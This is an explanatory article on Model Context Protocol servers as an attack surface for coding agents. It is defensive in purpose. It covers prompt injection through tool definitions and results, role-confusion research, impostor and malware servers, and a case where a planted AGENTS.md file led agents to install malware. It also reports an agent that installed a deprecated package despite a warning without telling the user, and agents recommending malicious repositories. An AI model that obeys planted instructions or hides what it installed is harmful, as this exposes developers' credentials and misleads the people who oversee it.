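# Model Context Protocol Servers as an Attack Surface for Coding Agents

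## What a tool server is and what a coding agent grants it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools. A tool is a function that a language model can request by name, such as searching an issue tracker or opening a pull request. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools for a developer. MCP servers connect the agent to services and data outside the project folder.

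Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol, and the company released it in November 2024. Until then, connecting N applications to M services could take N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support the next month. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. By July 2026 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated builds inflate download counts, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

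The US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol's adoption had moved faster than its security model, and that safe use depends mostly on how carefully people build and configure each part.

### Host, client and server

The host is the application the developer uses, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and creates a client for each server. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

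That separation between processes does not extend to the model's context, the text the model processes to produce its next output, because the host gathers material from every server there. A sentence from one server can therefore change what the model does with another. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to hand over messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

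Consider a developer who maintains a web service and has connected three servers to her coding agent:

- A code-hosting server, which the code host publishes and she runs on her laptop, lets the agent read issues and open pull requests. It holds an access token that can write to her repositories.
- An error-tracking server, which the tracking company runs on its own machines, lets the agent look up crash reports.
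- A community server draws diagrams of database schemas. She found it in a tutorial, and her host starts it with a package runner, a command such as npx that downloads a package and runs it in one step.

Her way of installing the diagram server is common. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run npx directly from a GitHub address without checking the integrity of the download.

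Connecting to a local server usually means running a program on the developer's machine, though its entry in the host's settings can look much like a remote server's, with a command in place of a web address. The usual transport for a local server is stdio (standard input and output). Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess and that the two exchange JSON-RPC messages, one per line, over the process's standard streams. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that the server runs with the same privileges as the client. On a typical laptop, those are the privileges of the developer's own account, which holds her source code, SSH keys and cloud credentials. The guidance recommends a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach, but the stdio transport does not supply one.

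A client reaches a remote server over Streamable HTTP, sending each message as an HTTP POST to a single address. The server's code runs on the operator's machine and has no direct access to the developer's disk. But the developer has no package to inspect, and the operator can change the code at any time and see everything the agent puts into a request. A flaw in the connecting software can also expose the developer's machine. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed such a flaw in mcp-remote, a tool that links clients to remote servers. A malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

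Some local servers also use HTTP. Other programs on the machine may then be able to reach them, and so may a web page that tricks the browser into treating a local address as the page's own. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the developer asks her agent to find out why the checkout page crashes. The sequence below follows the *Tools* specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

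1. The client for the error-tracking server sends a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a tool definition for each tool: a name, a natural-language description and an input schema, which lists the parameters and can describe each one in words. A definition may also carry annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.
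2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, along with those from her other two servers. Text by three different authors now sits before the model, and no tool has run yet.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, perhaps a search for recent errors on the checkout page. The host may show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow the call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require this.
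4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs whatever code sits behind that name. Nothing in the protocol ties the description to the code. A tool with the name `get_weather` can do anything its process has permission to do.
5. The server returns a result, which may contain text, images, links, structured data or an error message. The host adds it to the context, and the model decides what to do next. Here it might open the source file that the crash report mentions, write a fix and call the code-hosting server to propose it.

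A server can also interrupt step 4 by replying that it needs input, such as a username or a confirmation. The client then collects the input and resends the original call with the input attached.

The tool list can change after the developer has connected. A server can notify the client of a change, and the client then fetches the list again, so the tool definitions later in the model's context may differ from the ones the developer looked at when she first connected.

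### What the July 2026 revision changed

Many descriptions of MCP begin with a handshake and a session, which were part of the protocol up to its November 2025 version. In the handshake, the client and server exchanged versions and capabilities. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. This tied the client to one instance of the server, as Model Context Protocol explained in a preview of the protocol change.

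The final text of the protocol's 2026-07-28 version removes the handshake and the protocol-level session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any instance of the server can answer it. A client can call a new method, `server/discover`, to get a server's capabilities in advance. A server that must keep state between calls, such as an open browser window, gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Anyone who obtains that identifier might try to use it, so under the protocol's guidance servers must not accept possession of it as proof of identity.

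Some smaller changes matter more to someone deciding whether to connect a server. A server's tool list may still change over time or depend on the caller's permissions, but it must no longer vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests. This makes comparing today's list with an earlier copy more useful, though a malicious server may ignore the rule. Servers can no longer initiate requests, and they can ask the user for input only in reply to a request from the client. The maintainers also tightened the authorization rules.

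They also deprecated three features, including Sampling, which let a server use the client's model to generate text. Deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months. Clients that support both generations can fall back to the old handshake when they connect to an older server, so a developer in late 2026 will probably have both old and new servers connected.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described the overhaul as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That seems fair for people who run servers, who must now protect their own state. But the protocol already gave little protection to developers who only connect to a server. According to the project's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

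### Three routes to harm

A server can harm the developer through the code it runs, the text it places before the model and the credentials it holds.

Security teams are already familiar with attacks through a server's code. As soon as the host launches the diagram server, before the client has asked for any tool definitions, the package can read files, open network connections and install other software under the developer's account. The model takes no part in this, so its good judgement can't prevent it.

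According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), anyone who can write text into a field that the model reads can influence its decisions without altering any code. These fields include tool definitions, results and error messages. The model takes in tool definitions as trusted context, according to Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Securing the AI Agent*. An attacker who uses this route needs no access to the laptop because the agent already has it and can edit files, run commands and call the other servers. A remote server with no privileges of its own can therefore use the agent's.

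A server uses the developer's credentials to act on outside services in the developer's name. The NSA gives the GitHub MCP server as an example. Users granted it blanket access, and its tools could obtain read and write rights across private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy material from a private repository into a public one without the user's knowledge. Isolating the developer's laptop does not prevent this kind of damage, because it happens on the code host's machines.

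For the developer's three servers, the exposure looks like this:

| Server | Code on her laptop | Text in the model's context | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting | The code host's own program, with her account's privileges | Issues and comments, which on a public repository strangers can write | A token that can write to her repositories |
| Error-tracking | None, barring a flaw in the client | Crash reports, including whatever visitors sent to her web service | Access to her error-tracking account |
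| Diagram | A stranger's package, with her account's privileges | Definitions and results from an author she does not know | None of its own, but its process can read those stored on her disk |

The last cell shows how the routes combine. If her host keeps the code-hosting token in a settings file, the diagram server can read that file without any mistake by the agent, unless something confines the server.

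### Why a model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The term dates from 2022. In a typical case, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one application contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. This example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). Security specialists call this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the AI system and only writes something that it later processes.

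The title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no way to enforce this separation. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and predicts the next token. Developers can train it to give priority to some passages or mark others as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between them. He expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

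Model developers wrap each passage of text in markers for its role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each role a different level of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how these markers affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening.

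Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, both under the correct markers and when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text. In other models, text that sounded like a user's still registered mostly as user text when it was inside tool-output markers. The models were inferring the speaker from style, which an attacker controls.

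In the same experiments, models resisted many attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid plain commands in a web page that an agent was to summarise, five of six models followed them at most 2% of the time, and the sixth 26%. Attacks that imitated a more trusted role succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier detected the least confusion about roles to 70% where it detected the most. The models in the attack tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do better against these attacks. But a low failure rate against known attacks does not guarantee protection, because an attacker can keep rewording them.

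David C therefore advises assuming that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. For the developer with three servers, that means asking what a stranger could do with her repository token.

### Four kinds of dangerous server

Servers become dangerous in different ways, and a check that catches one kind can miss another entirely.

A malicious server is designed to do harm. Its author may give it a useful function or a name close to that of a well-known server so that the developer will install it. If the diagram server were malicious, the best time to stop it would be before its first launch.

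An honest server that an attacker has taken over is harder to catch, because it may have deserved its approval at the time. *MCP-38* (2026) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a calculator server passes review, and six months later someone compromises the maintainer's account and adds instructions for stealing cloud credentials to a tool description. The developer has already approved the tool and never sees the change. In the other, the domain name of a trusted remote server expires, an attacker buys it, and every client connects to the new owner. Both cases rely on a real gap in the protocol. *MCPThreatHive* points out that MCP does not require servers to sign their tool definitions or pin their versions, and the list of changes in the July revision does not add such a requirement.

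A server written in good faith can still have vulnerabilities. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues ran an automated code analysis over 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Such an analysis does not establish how many of these an attacker could exploit in practice. But MCP makes ordinary bugs easier to reach. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), servers often have direct access to files, processes and the network, and the agent is responsible by default for composing safe arguments. If a server passes an argument to the command line without checking it, an attacker who can influence the model's choice of argument may be able to run commands.

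It can be hard to tell a malicious maintainer from a careless one. *MCP-38* also describes a hypothetical maintainer who adds usage reporting that sends every user's API keys to the maintainer's own analytics server. The keys are exposed whether or not the maintainer intended it.

Finally, an honest server can relay hostile content while working as intended. In its threat model, *Breaking the Protocol* lists this ability separately from control of a server. The adversary plants text in web pages or documents that servers later retrieve. Similarly, a visitor who can make the web service log an error can put text into the crash reports that the agent reads through the error-tracking server. The specification requires servers to sanitize their output, but the tracking company cannot know which sentence in a stack trace a model will treat as an instruction, and deleting parts of the report would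 make the tracker less useful. The visitor's text would still reach the developer's agent even if she verified the publisher, read all the server's code and pinned its version.

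## Choosing a source: registries, marketplaces and impostor servers

The developer found her diagram server in a tutorial. A similar tool could have come from her database vendor, the official MCP registry, a third-party marketplace, a package registry such as npm, or a repository she cloned herself. A registry is a public catalogue where people find or install servers. Some of these sources confirm which account or domain published a server, and a few scan its code or tool descriptions. She can't know from either check how the server will behave once it runs.

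### What each source checks

The company that runs a service she already uses is usually the best source for that service's server. Her code-hosting and error-tracking servers both came from such companies. If she follows a link from the company's documentation, she can tell from the web domain who published the server, and she already trusts that company with the data. She still depends on its engineers to have reviewed the code. There may be no such company for the diagram server.

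The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still in preview in late November 2026. It stores a short metadata file for each server, not the server's code. The file gives the server's name, the location of its package or its remote address, and instructions for starting it. The launch post called this metadata "self-reported information".

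The registry verifies names. A publisher signed in with the GitHub account `alice` can use only names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. Under Model Context Protocol's authentication rules, a publisher must prove control of example.com to use a name that begins with `com.example/`. The registry then looks for the same name inside the package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must include the name in its `package.json` file, a PyPI package in its README and a container image in a label. StackOne explains in a guide for publishers that a remote server's address must be on the verified domain.

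An entry therefore shows that one party controls both the account and the package, but not who Alice is. The check has also failed at least once, according to *CVE-2026-45781* in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. Before version 1.7.9 of the registry software, a publisher could list someone else's container image if the image's host was rejecting the registry's requests for arriving too fast. OSV rates the flaw as low in severity, which seems right because an impostor could list a stranger's image but couldn't change it.

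According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, the maintainers of the official registry leave security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that draw on the official registry's entries. Under the *Moderation Policy*, "consumers should assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed entry stays readable through the registry's API with its status set to "deleted", so a marketplace that ignores the status could keep listing the server.

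In 2025 the security company Socket quoted registry maintainer Tadas Antanavicius as deferring source-code scanning and measures against tool poisoning (prompt injection placed in a tool definition) to later versions. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbid publishers from falsely implying that a third party endorses their server. But the maintainers have limited capacity to moderate, so they rely on others to report impostors.

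GitHub runs a smaller, curated registry. When GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* appeared, the registry held 44 servers, including ones from Microsoft, HashiCorp and Stripe, and publishers had to email GitHub to ask for inclusion. GitHub planned to let publishers add servers themselves, which could make inclusion a weaker sign that a server is trustworthy. An organisation can also set up an internal registry of servers it has vetted and have VS Code block all others.

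Third-party marketplaces set their own rules. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, PulseMCP and Smithery among the registries for the protocol. According to *Registry-level MCP security* (Dhanave, 2025), Smithery was scanning its servers by April 2025 so that users would see a warning about a poisoned tool description before connecting.

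Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI. Both show which account owns a package and run their own scans. npm also has scopes, which are prefixes such as `@company/` that only their owner can publish under. A name without a scope goes to whoever claims it first.

A developer gets the least help vetting a server when she clones its repository. GitHub shows which account owns the repository, but no package registry scans the code before it reaches her laptop.

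| Source | Publisher | Code | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own server | The vendor's domain, if she starts from its documentation | The vendor's own review | No independent check |
| Official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain, and of the package | Left to package registries and marketplaces | No check |
| GitHub's registry | As above, plus GitHub's decision to include the server | No review that GitHub's guide describes | No check that the guide describes |
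| Third-party marketplace | Varies | Varies; Smithery has scanned its listings | Varies |
| Package registry | Control of the account that owns the name | Automated scans | No promise about how its tools will act |
| Cloned repository | Control of the GitHub account | No check before she clones it | No check |

### What OX Security found in 15,465 listings

The official registry relies on the marketplaces for closer checks. OX Security, which sells security products and so gains from alarm about this, looked into whether the marketplaces make such checks twice in 2026.

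In April, OX Security researchers submitted a malicious test server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it, according to the company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Its later summary, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, adds that the nine registries accepted the server without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

The second study looked at servers that were already listed. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, described it in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed to The Hacker News. His team collected 15,465 listings, reduced them to 5,095 unique hostnames (the network names at which servers can be reached), and examined where each one led. He puts the number of registries at five, but *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names only three: the official registry, GitHub's, and the marketplace of the coding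 agent Cline. This makes it harder to tell which registries the results describe.

About 117 of the hostnames (2.3%) no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Registering one would be enough for the hypothetical domain takeover that *MCP-38* described, though OX did not report that anyone had done so.

Another 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, sent their traffic through consumer tunnelling services, mostly ngrok. These services make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so the publicly listed servers using them were probably running on home networks. That may be harmless for a hobby project, but a developer who sends company data to one is trusting somebody's personal computer. She can often spot such a server because the tunnelling company's name may appear in its address.

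OX also found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Server location matters to an organisation with rules about where its data may go, but it is otherwise poor evidence of danger, since a German company, for example, has good reason to run its server in Germany.

Siman Tov Bustan concludes that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review". Looking up hostnames can't establish that, and Smithery's scanning and GitHub's refusal of the test server are both exceptions. The April test is better evidence, and it shows that a listing alone offers little assurance. He also points out that the operator of a remote server can run code that differs entirely from the public repository, so in any catalogue, however careful, a review of the repository may not cover the code that actually runs.

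### How an impostor borrows a name

Name squatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a trusted one. It works well against users of MCP servers because a launch command may identify the software only by its package name. If the name is wrong, the package runner downloads and starts the wrong program without showing a warning.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* records an unscoped npm package named `mcp-server-github`, which a developer could easily mistake for GitHub's own server. During installation, before any other program had used it, the package sent details of the machine to an address its author controlled. OSV advises treating any computer that installed it as fully compromised. In a similar case, iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* quotes the owner of the email service Postmark as saying that the npm package `postmark-mcp` was "impersonating our name".

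Attackers imitate account names too. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a GitHub account called Naveenkm007 that closely copied the profile of an established developer, Naveenkm07, and offered an MCP server containing malware. The official registry's name check would stop the impostor from publishing under the real developer's name, but it would accept the name with the extra zero because the impostor does own that account.

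In the case of the Oura Ring, a device that tracks sleep and other health data, the attackers copied a whole project. The engineer Tomek Korbak had published a server that let AI assistants query the ring's data. According to Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the group behind the SmartLoader malware spent months building a believable copy:

1. It created a clean copy of Korbak's project and further copies under other accounts, so that the project seemed to have a community.
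2. It published a version with malware under a new account and listed the other accounts as contributors, but not Korbak.
3. It submitted this version to registries, and MCP Market listed it next to genuine servers.

The source code matched the original. The malware was in an extra file in the downloadable release, so a developer who read the code on GitHub and then downloaded the release would have missed it. The malware installed StealC, a program that steals browser passwords, crypto wallets and developer credentials.

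Straiker's description of the network calls for some caution. The company sells protection against such servers, and one username on its list of fake accounts is also the byline on many posts on the blog of Glama, an MCP server directory. Straiker may have mistaken a real person's copy of the project for part of the network. Its findings about the cloning and the malware don't depend on that account, but the apparent mistake shows how hard it is, even for specialists, to judge from outside whether an account is genuine.

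By July 2026, attackers were carrying out this kind of imitation in bulk. Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories in a campaign called FakeGit, which also delivered SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packaged instructions that extend an agent. One was advertised as a server with 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but its download contained no server.

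Island found more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public catalogues, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the catalogues had collected them automatically. Some catalogues also reproduced the attackers' README, including the link to the malware. Finding the same server on GitHub and in two catalogues may therefore be little reason for a developer to trust it, because all three pages could repeat text written by one author.

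### MIOU and the price of a good reputation

Without real verification, developers tend to rely on popularity and signs of activity, and the operation known as MIOU faked both. The security company Apiiro published an analysis of the operation on 26 November 2026, and The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported it the following week.

Two of the operation's servers posed as tools for Lighter and Aster, crypto exchanges whose traders earn points toward token giveaways. The servers offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. They belonged to a set of 36 live repositories that also included trading bots and wallet tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

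The victim had to find one of the servers, clone it and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the agent started the server, the server's main function launched a hidden task. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, the server installed its dependencies and began downloading an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after launch. On a later start, the download began after about 7 seconds.

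The payload installed two programs. The first, Beretta, stole browser data, crypto wallets and data from applications such as the password manager KeePass. The second monitored the clipboard and, when the user copied a crypto address, replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers to divert payments.

All this began before the agent called its first tool, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. The attackers didn't need prompt injection or a flaw in the agent.

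The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, with the first payments in February. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. Even so, the total doesn't measure victims' losses or how much of the money came through the two MCP servers. Apiiro published no count of victims.

Apiiro then ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18. Apiiro chose the searches, so the one-in-three rate can't be generalized to GitHub as a whole, and the top-ranked MIOU repositories weren't necessarily MCP servers. But a developer looking for this sort of tool could easily have found the malware first.

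The repositories also looked popular and well maintained. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the ones Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from a farm of accounts created in batches. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 commits.

Stars and commits failed as signals because they are easy to produce. A star takes a free account and a click, and a script can commit trivial changes all day. The same operation had also manipulated search rank, so rank wasn't independent evidence. A developer who saw a top result with many stars and a commit from that morning might have counted three points in its favour, although the attacker had produced all three.

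GitHub's guide to its registry suggests using stars and verified organisations to assess servers quickly, and calls thousands of stars on a server from a verified organisation a "strong signal". Nearly all of that signal comes from the verified organisation. If Microsoft's verified account publishes a server, for example, the number of stars hardly matters.

MIOU used only GitHub, so scanners at npm and PyPI never had a package to examine. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by the day of Apiiro's report, but ThreatRoundup notes that the operation was still adding new ones two days later. Anyone who ran one of the servers on Windows can check for `msedgeview.dll` in the `Microsoft\EdgeWebView` folder of their local application data, where the real Edge browser doesn't keep a file of that name.

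### When the agent picks the server

A developer can ask her agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" and leave it to find a package, without ever seeing a search page or a star count. The server's source then depends on how the agent tends to choose packages.

Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT, both using web search, for a free Walmart MCP server, and both recommended a malicious repository from the FakeGit campaign. In a similar test with a skill, Claude Code recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it noticed the malicious repository's suspicious contents and refused to recommend it. These individual demonstrations don't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can find an impostor without anyone sending it a link.

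An agent can also take a package name from memory. Glow Labs, a security research group, examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing or suggesting MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which an agent passed over the server GitHub maintains and chose an old reference server from Anthropic. The old server's repository carries a notice that no security updates are coming.

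In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appeared to have taken the old package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for that package by name. The training data explanation is plausible because years of tutorials may have left far more mentions of the old name in that data than notices of the package's retirement. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor and the Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

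Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server was installed or suggested, and left out those in which the agent chose a maintained one. The 98% figure therefore shows where the outdated names came from, but not how often agents choose an outdated server. An agent that chose one only once in a thousand installations could produce the same figure.

Downloads also suggest that the old packages remain in use. Since July 2025, developers and automated systems have made more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted. Glow Labs also found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. Nobody plans to fix these flaws, though Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used them.

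Telling the agent to look a package up first may not help. Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen reports a session in which the agent checked npm, received a deprecation notice for the package, and installed it anyway without telling the user. It is safer for the developer to choose the package and give the agent its exact name.

### A provenance check for the diagram server

Before her host starts the diagram server, the developer can check its provenance, meaning its origin and the chain of people through whom it reached her. The steps below are ordered from most to least likely to settle the question.

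1. **Look for a better-placed publisher.** She opens her database vendor's documentation by typing the address herself and looks for an official server that draws diagrams. If there is one, she can use it and drop the community server. She should also ask whether she needs a server at all, since an ordinary program may draw the diagram without any connection to her agent.
2. **Find the exact name of what would run.** The tutorial's command contains a package name or a repository address. She copies it and compares it, character by character, with the name that the project itself uses. A missing scope or an extra zero would matter here. She doesn't ask the agent to supply the name from memory.
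3. **Follow the links in both directions.** The package's npm page may point to a repository, but a publisher can point to a repository that belongs to somebody else. So she opens the repository and checks that its own instructions name the same package. An entry in the official MCP Registry helps, because the registry has already matched the package to an account or domain. She reads the account name in the entry and ignores the display title.
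4. **Find out whether the project is the original.** She searches for older projects with the same description and compares their authors, creation dates and earliest commits. Identical source code is no comfort, since the Oura impostor had that too. Stars, copies, contributor counts, recent commits and marketplace listings get no weight.
5. **Look for the author outside GitHub.** A link to the account from a company's website or a university page is useful because an impostor would have to break into that site to forge it. An author with no such trail may be perfectly honest, but she would have no evidence either way.
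6. **Check that someone still maintains it.** She looks for an archive notice on the repository and a deprecation notice on the package.
7. **See what form the download takes.** If the instructions tell her to run a program from a ZIP file, she stops. Island recommends rejecting any server that installs through a downloaded executable. That rule will exclude some honest projects, but for a tool that draws diagrams the loss is small.

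If the third step shows that the repository's instructions name a different package from the tutorial, the tutorial may be out of date, or someone may have registered a similar name and written the tutorial to promote it. She doesn't need to find out which, because in either case she discards the tutorial's command and starts again with the name in the repository. If she concludes that the package is an impostor, Model Context Protocol's guidance is to report it to the package registry and open an issue on the official registry's GitHub page.

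Suppose instead that everything matches. The package belongs to one developer, who has worked on it for two years and has a page at the university where he teaches. She now has good reason to think that he wrote the server and is who he appears to be, but she hasn't yet seen any of the code that will run under her account.

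## Checking the launch command and the server's code

The tutorial for the diagram server ends with a name, a command and some arguments for the developer to paste into her host's settings. Once she saves them, the host runs that command under her account whenever it starts the server. Adding a local server therefore means approving a command, so she should know what each part of it does.

### Consent to the exact command

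Some hosts offer one-click setup, in which a link or button fills in the settings for the user. Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires these hosts to show a consent dialog before they run the command. The dialog must:

- show the exact command, including its arguments, without truncation
- identify it as a potentially dangerous operation that runs code on the user's system
- require explicit approval and let the user cancel

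The guidance also recommends that hosts highlight risky patterns, such as `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), and warn about commands that access the home directory or SSH keys.

The ban on truncation matters because the dialog could otherwise cut off the harmful part of a long command. But even a complete command may reveal little. The command for the diagram server might be `npx -y` followed by a package name. The `-y` flag makes npx install the package without asking for confirmation, and the name doesn't show what code the package contains.

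These rules cover only one-click setup. A developer who pastes the lines into a settings file by hand may not see a dialog, so she has to check the command herself. For the diagram server, she would expect a package runner, the package name she has already verified, perhaps a version number, and the address of her database. If the command downloads a script from a web address or contains a block of encoded text, she shouldn't run it, because an honest author has little reason to start a diagram tool that way.

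### Is launching a command a design flaw?

OX Security argues that the protocol itself is at fault, because under stdio the host runs whatever command its configuration contains. The company calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and says it exposes up to 200,000 servers to complete takeover. Its researchers filed more than 30 disclosure reports between November 2025 and April 2026, according to MCPProxy (2026). VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* counts more than ten resulting CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) rated high or critical. The affected products include LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and Windsurf.

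OX wanted Anthropic to fix the root cause. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four proposals: replace free-form commands with a manifest, block high-risk programs by default, require an explicit "dangerous mode" setting for commands with dynamic arguments, and have marketplaces demand manifests signed by verified developers.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", the only word it has put on the record, according to VentureBeat. According to OX, Anthropic argues that stdio's execution model is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitizing its input. MCPProxy reports that Anthropic's updated guidance advises caution with stdio adapters and that the researchers considered this ineffective.

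Whether Anthropic or OX is right depends on who can write the configuration. If only the developer can, Anthropic's position holds, because she could already run any command on her laptop and the host gives her no new power. OX's fixes would also do little to protect her, because a rule that permits Node.js and Python, which most servers need, permits any malware written for them.

The answer is different for a web application that lets its users add MCP servers. If the application accepts stdio entries, it runs commands that users enter on the company's machine, so anyone who can reach the form can run code there. The application's developers should prevent this. But so many products have had related flaws that OX has a good case for safer defaults in the shared software, which would prevent more harm than fixing each product separately.

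A repository can also supply configuration. Check Point researchers found that OpenAI's Codex CLI ran MCP server entries from a project folder without warning, as Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports. Someone who cloned a repository with a crafted settings file and used Codex there could run an attacker's command. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0. *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a similar problem in Claude Code, where a project setting could approve, without the user's consent, every server the repository declared. Anthropic has since patched it.

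The agent may also be able to write the configuration. *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite* (2026) describes a flaw in Kiro, a coding environment from AWS. A poisoned web page could make Kiro silently rewrite its own list of MCP servers and run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. It was Kiro's third flaw of this general kind in about a year.

Calling this behavior "expected" is therefore fair when a host runs its owner's command, but not when a stranger, a repository or a web page can supply the command. OX's figure of 200,000 servers errs toward overstating the risk. An attacker gains nothing from the way a host launches a server unless they can influence its configuration, so the number of servers that use stdio doesn't show how many are open to attack.

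### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an attack that made a coding agent change its own configuration. The company's product had stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*.

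Coding agents read `AGENTS.md` when they start in a folder and treat it as working instructions. This is useful in a project folder, where the developer or her colleagues wrote the file. But whoever runs a web page can make it save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems block unknown programs from the internet until the user approves them, but they don't do this for text files. Nobody knows how the file reached this customer's machine.

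*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a 13 KB file that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the malicious package as a tool to install before starting the user's task.

Forever Security tested the attack with a page that saved the attacker's original file to Downloads. When the company started Codex in that folder, inside an isolated virtual machine, Codex fetched and ran the real malware. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts in the company's tests, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*.

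The 90% applies once the file is in place and the agent has started in that folder. It doesn't measure how often developers encounter such a file. Forever found the file on one customer's machine. The company says about half its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but elsewhere in its report "half" is the share of companies whose employees use these agents at all. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents.

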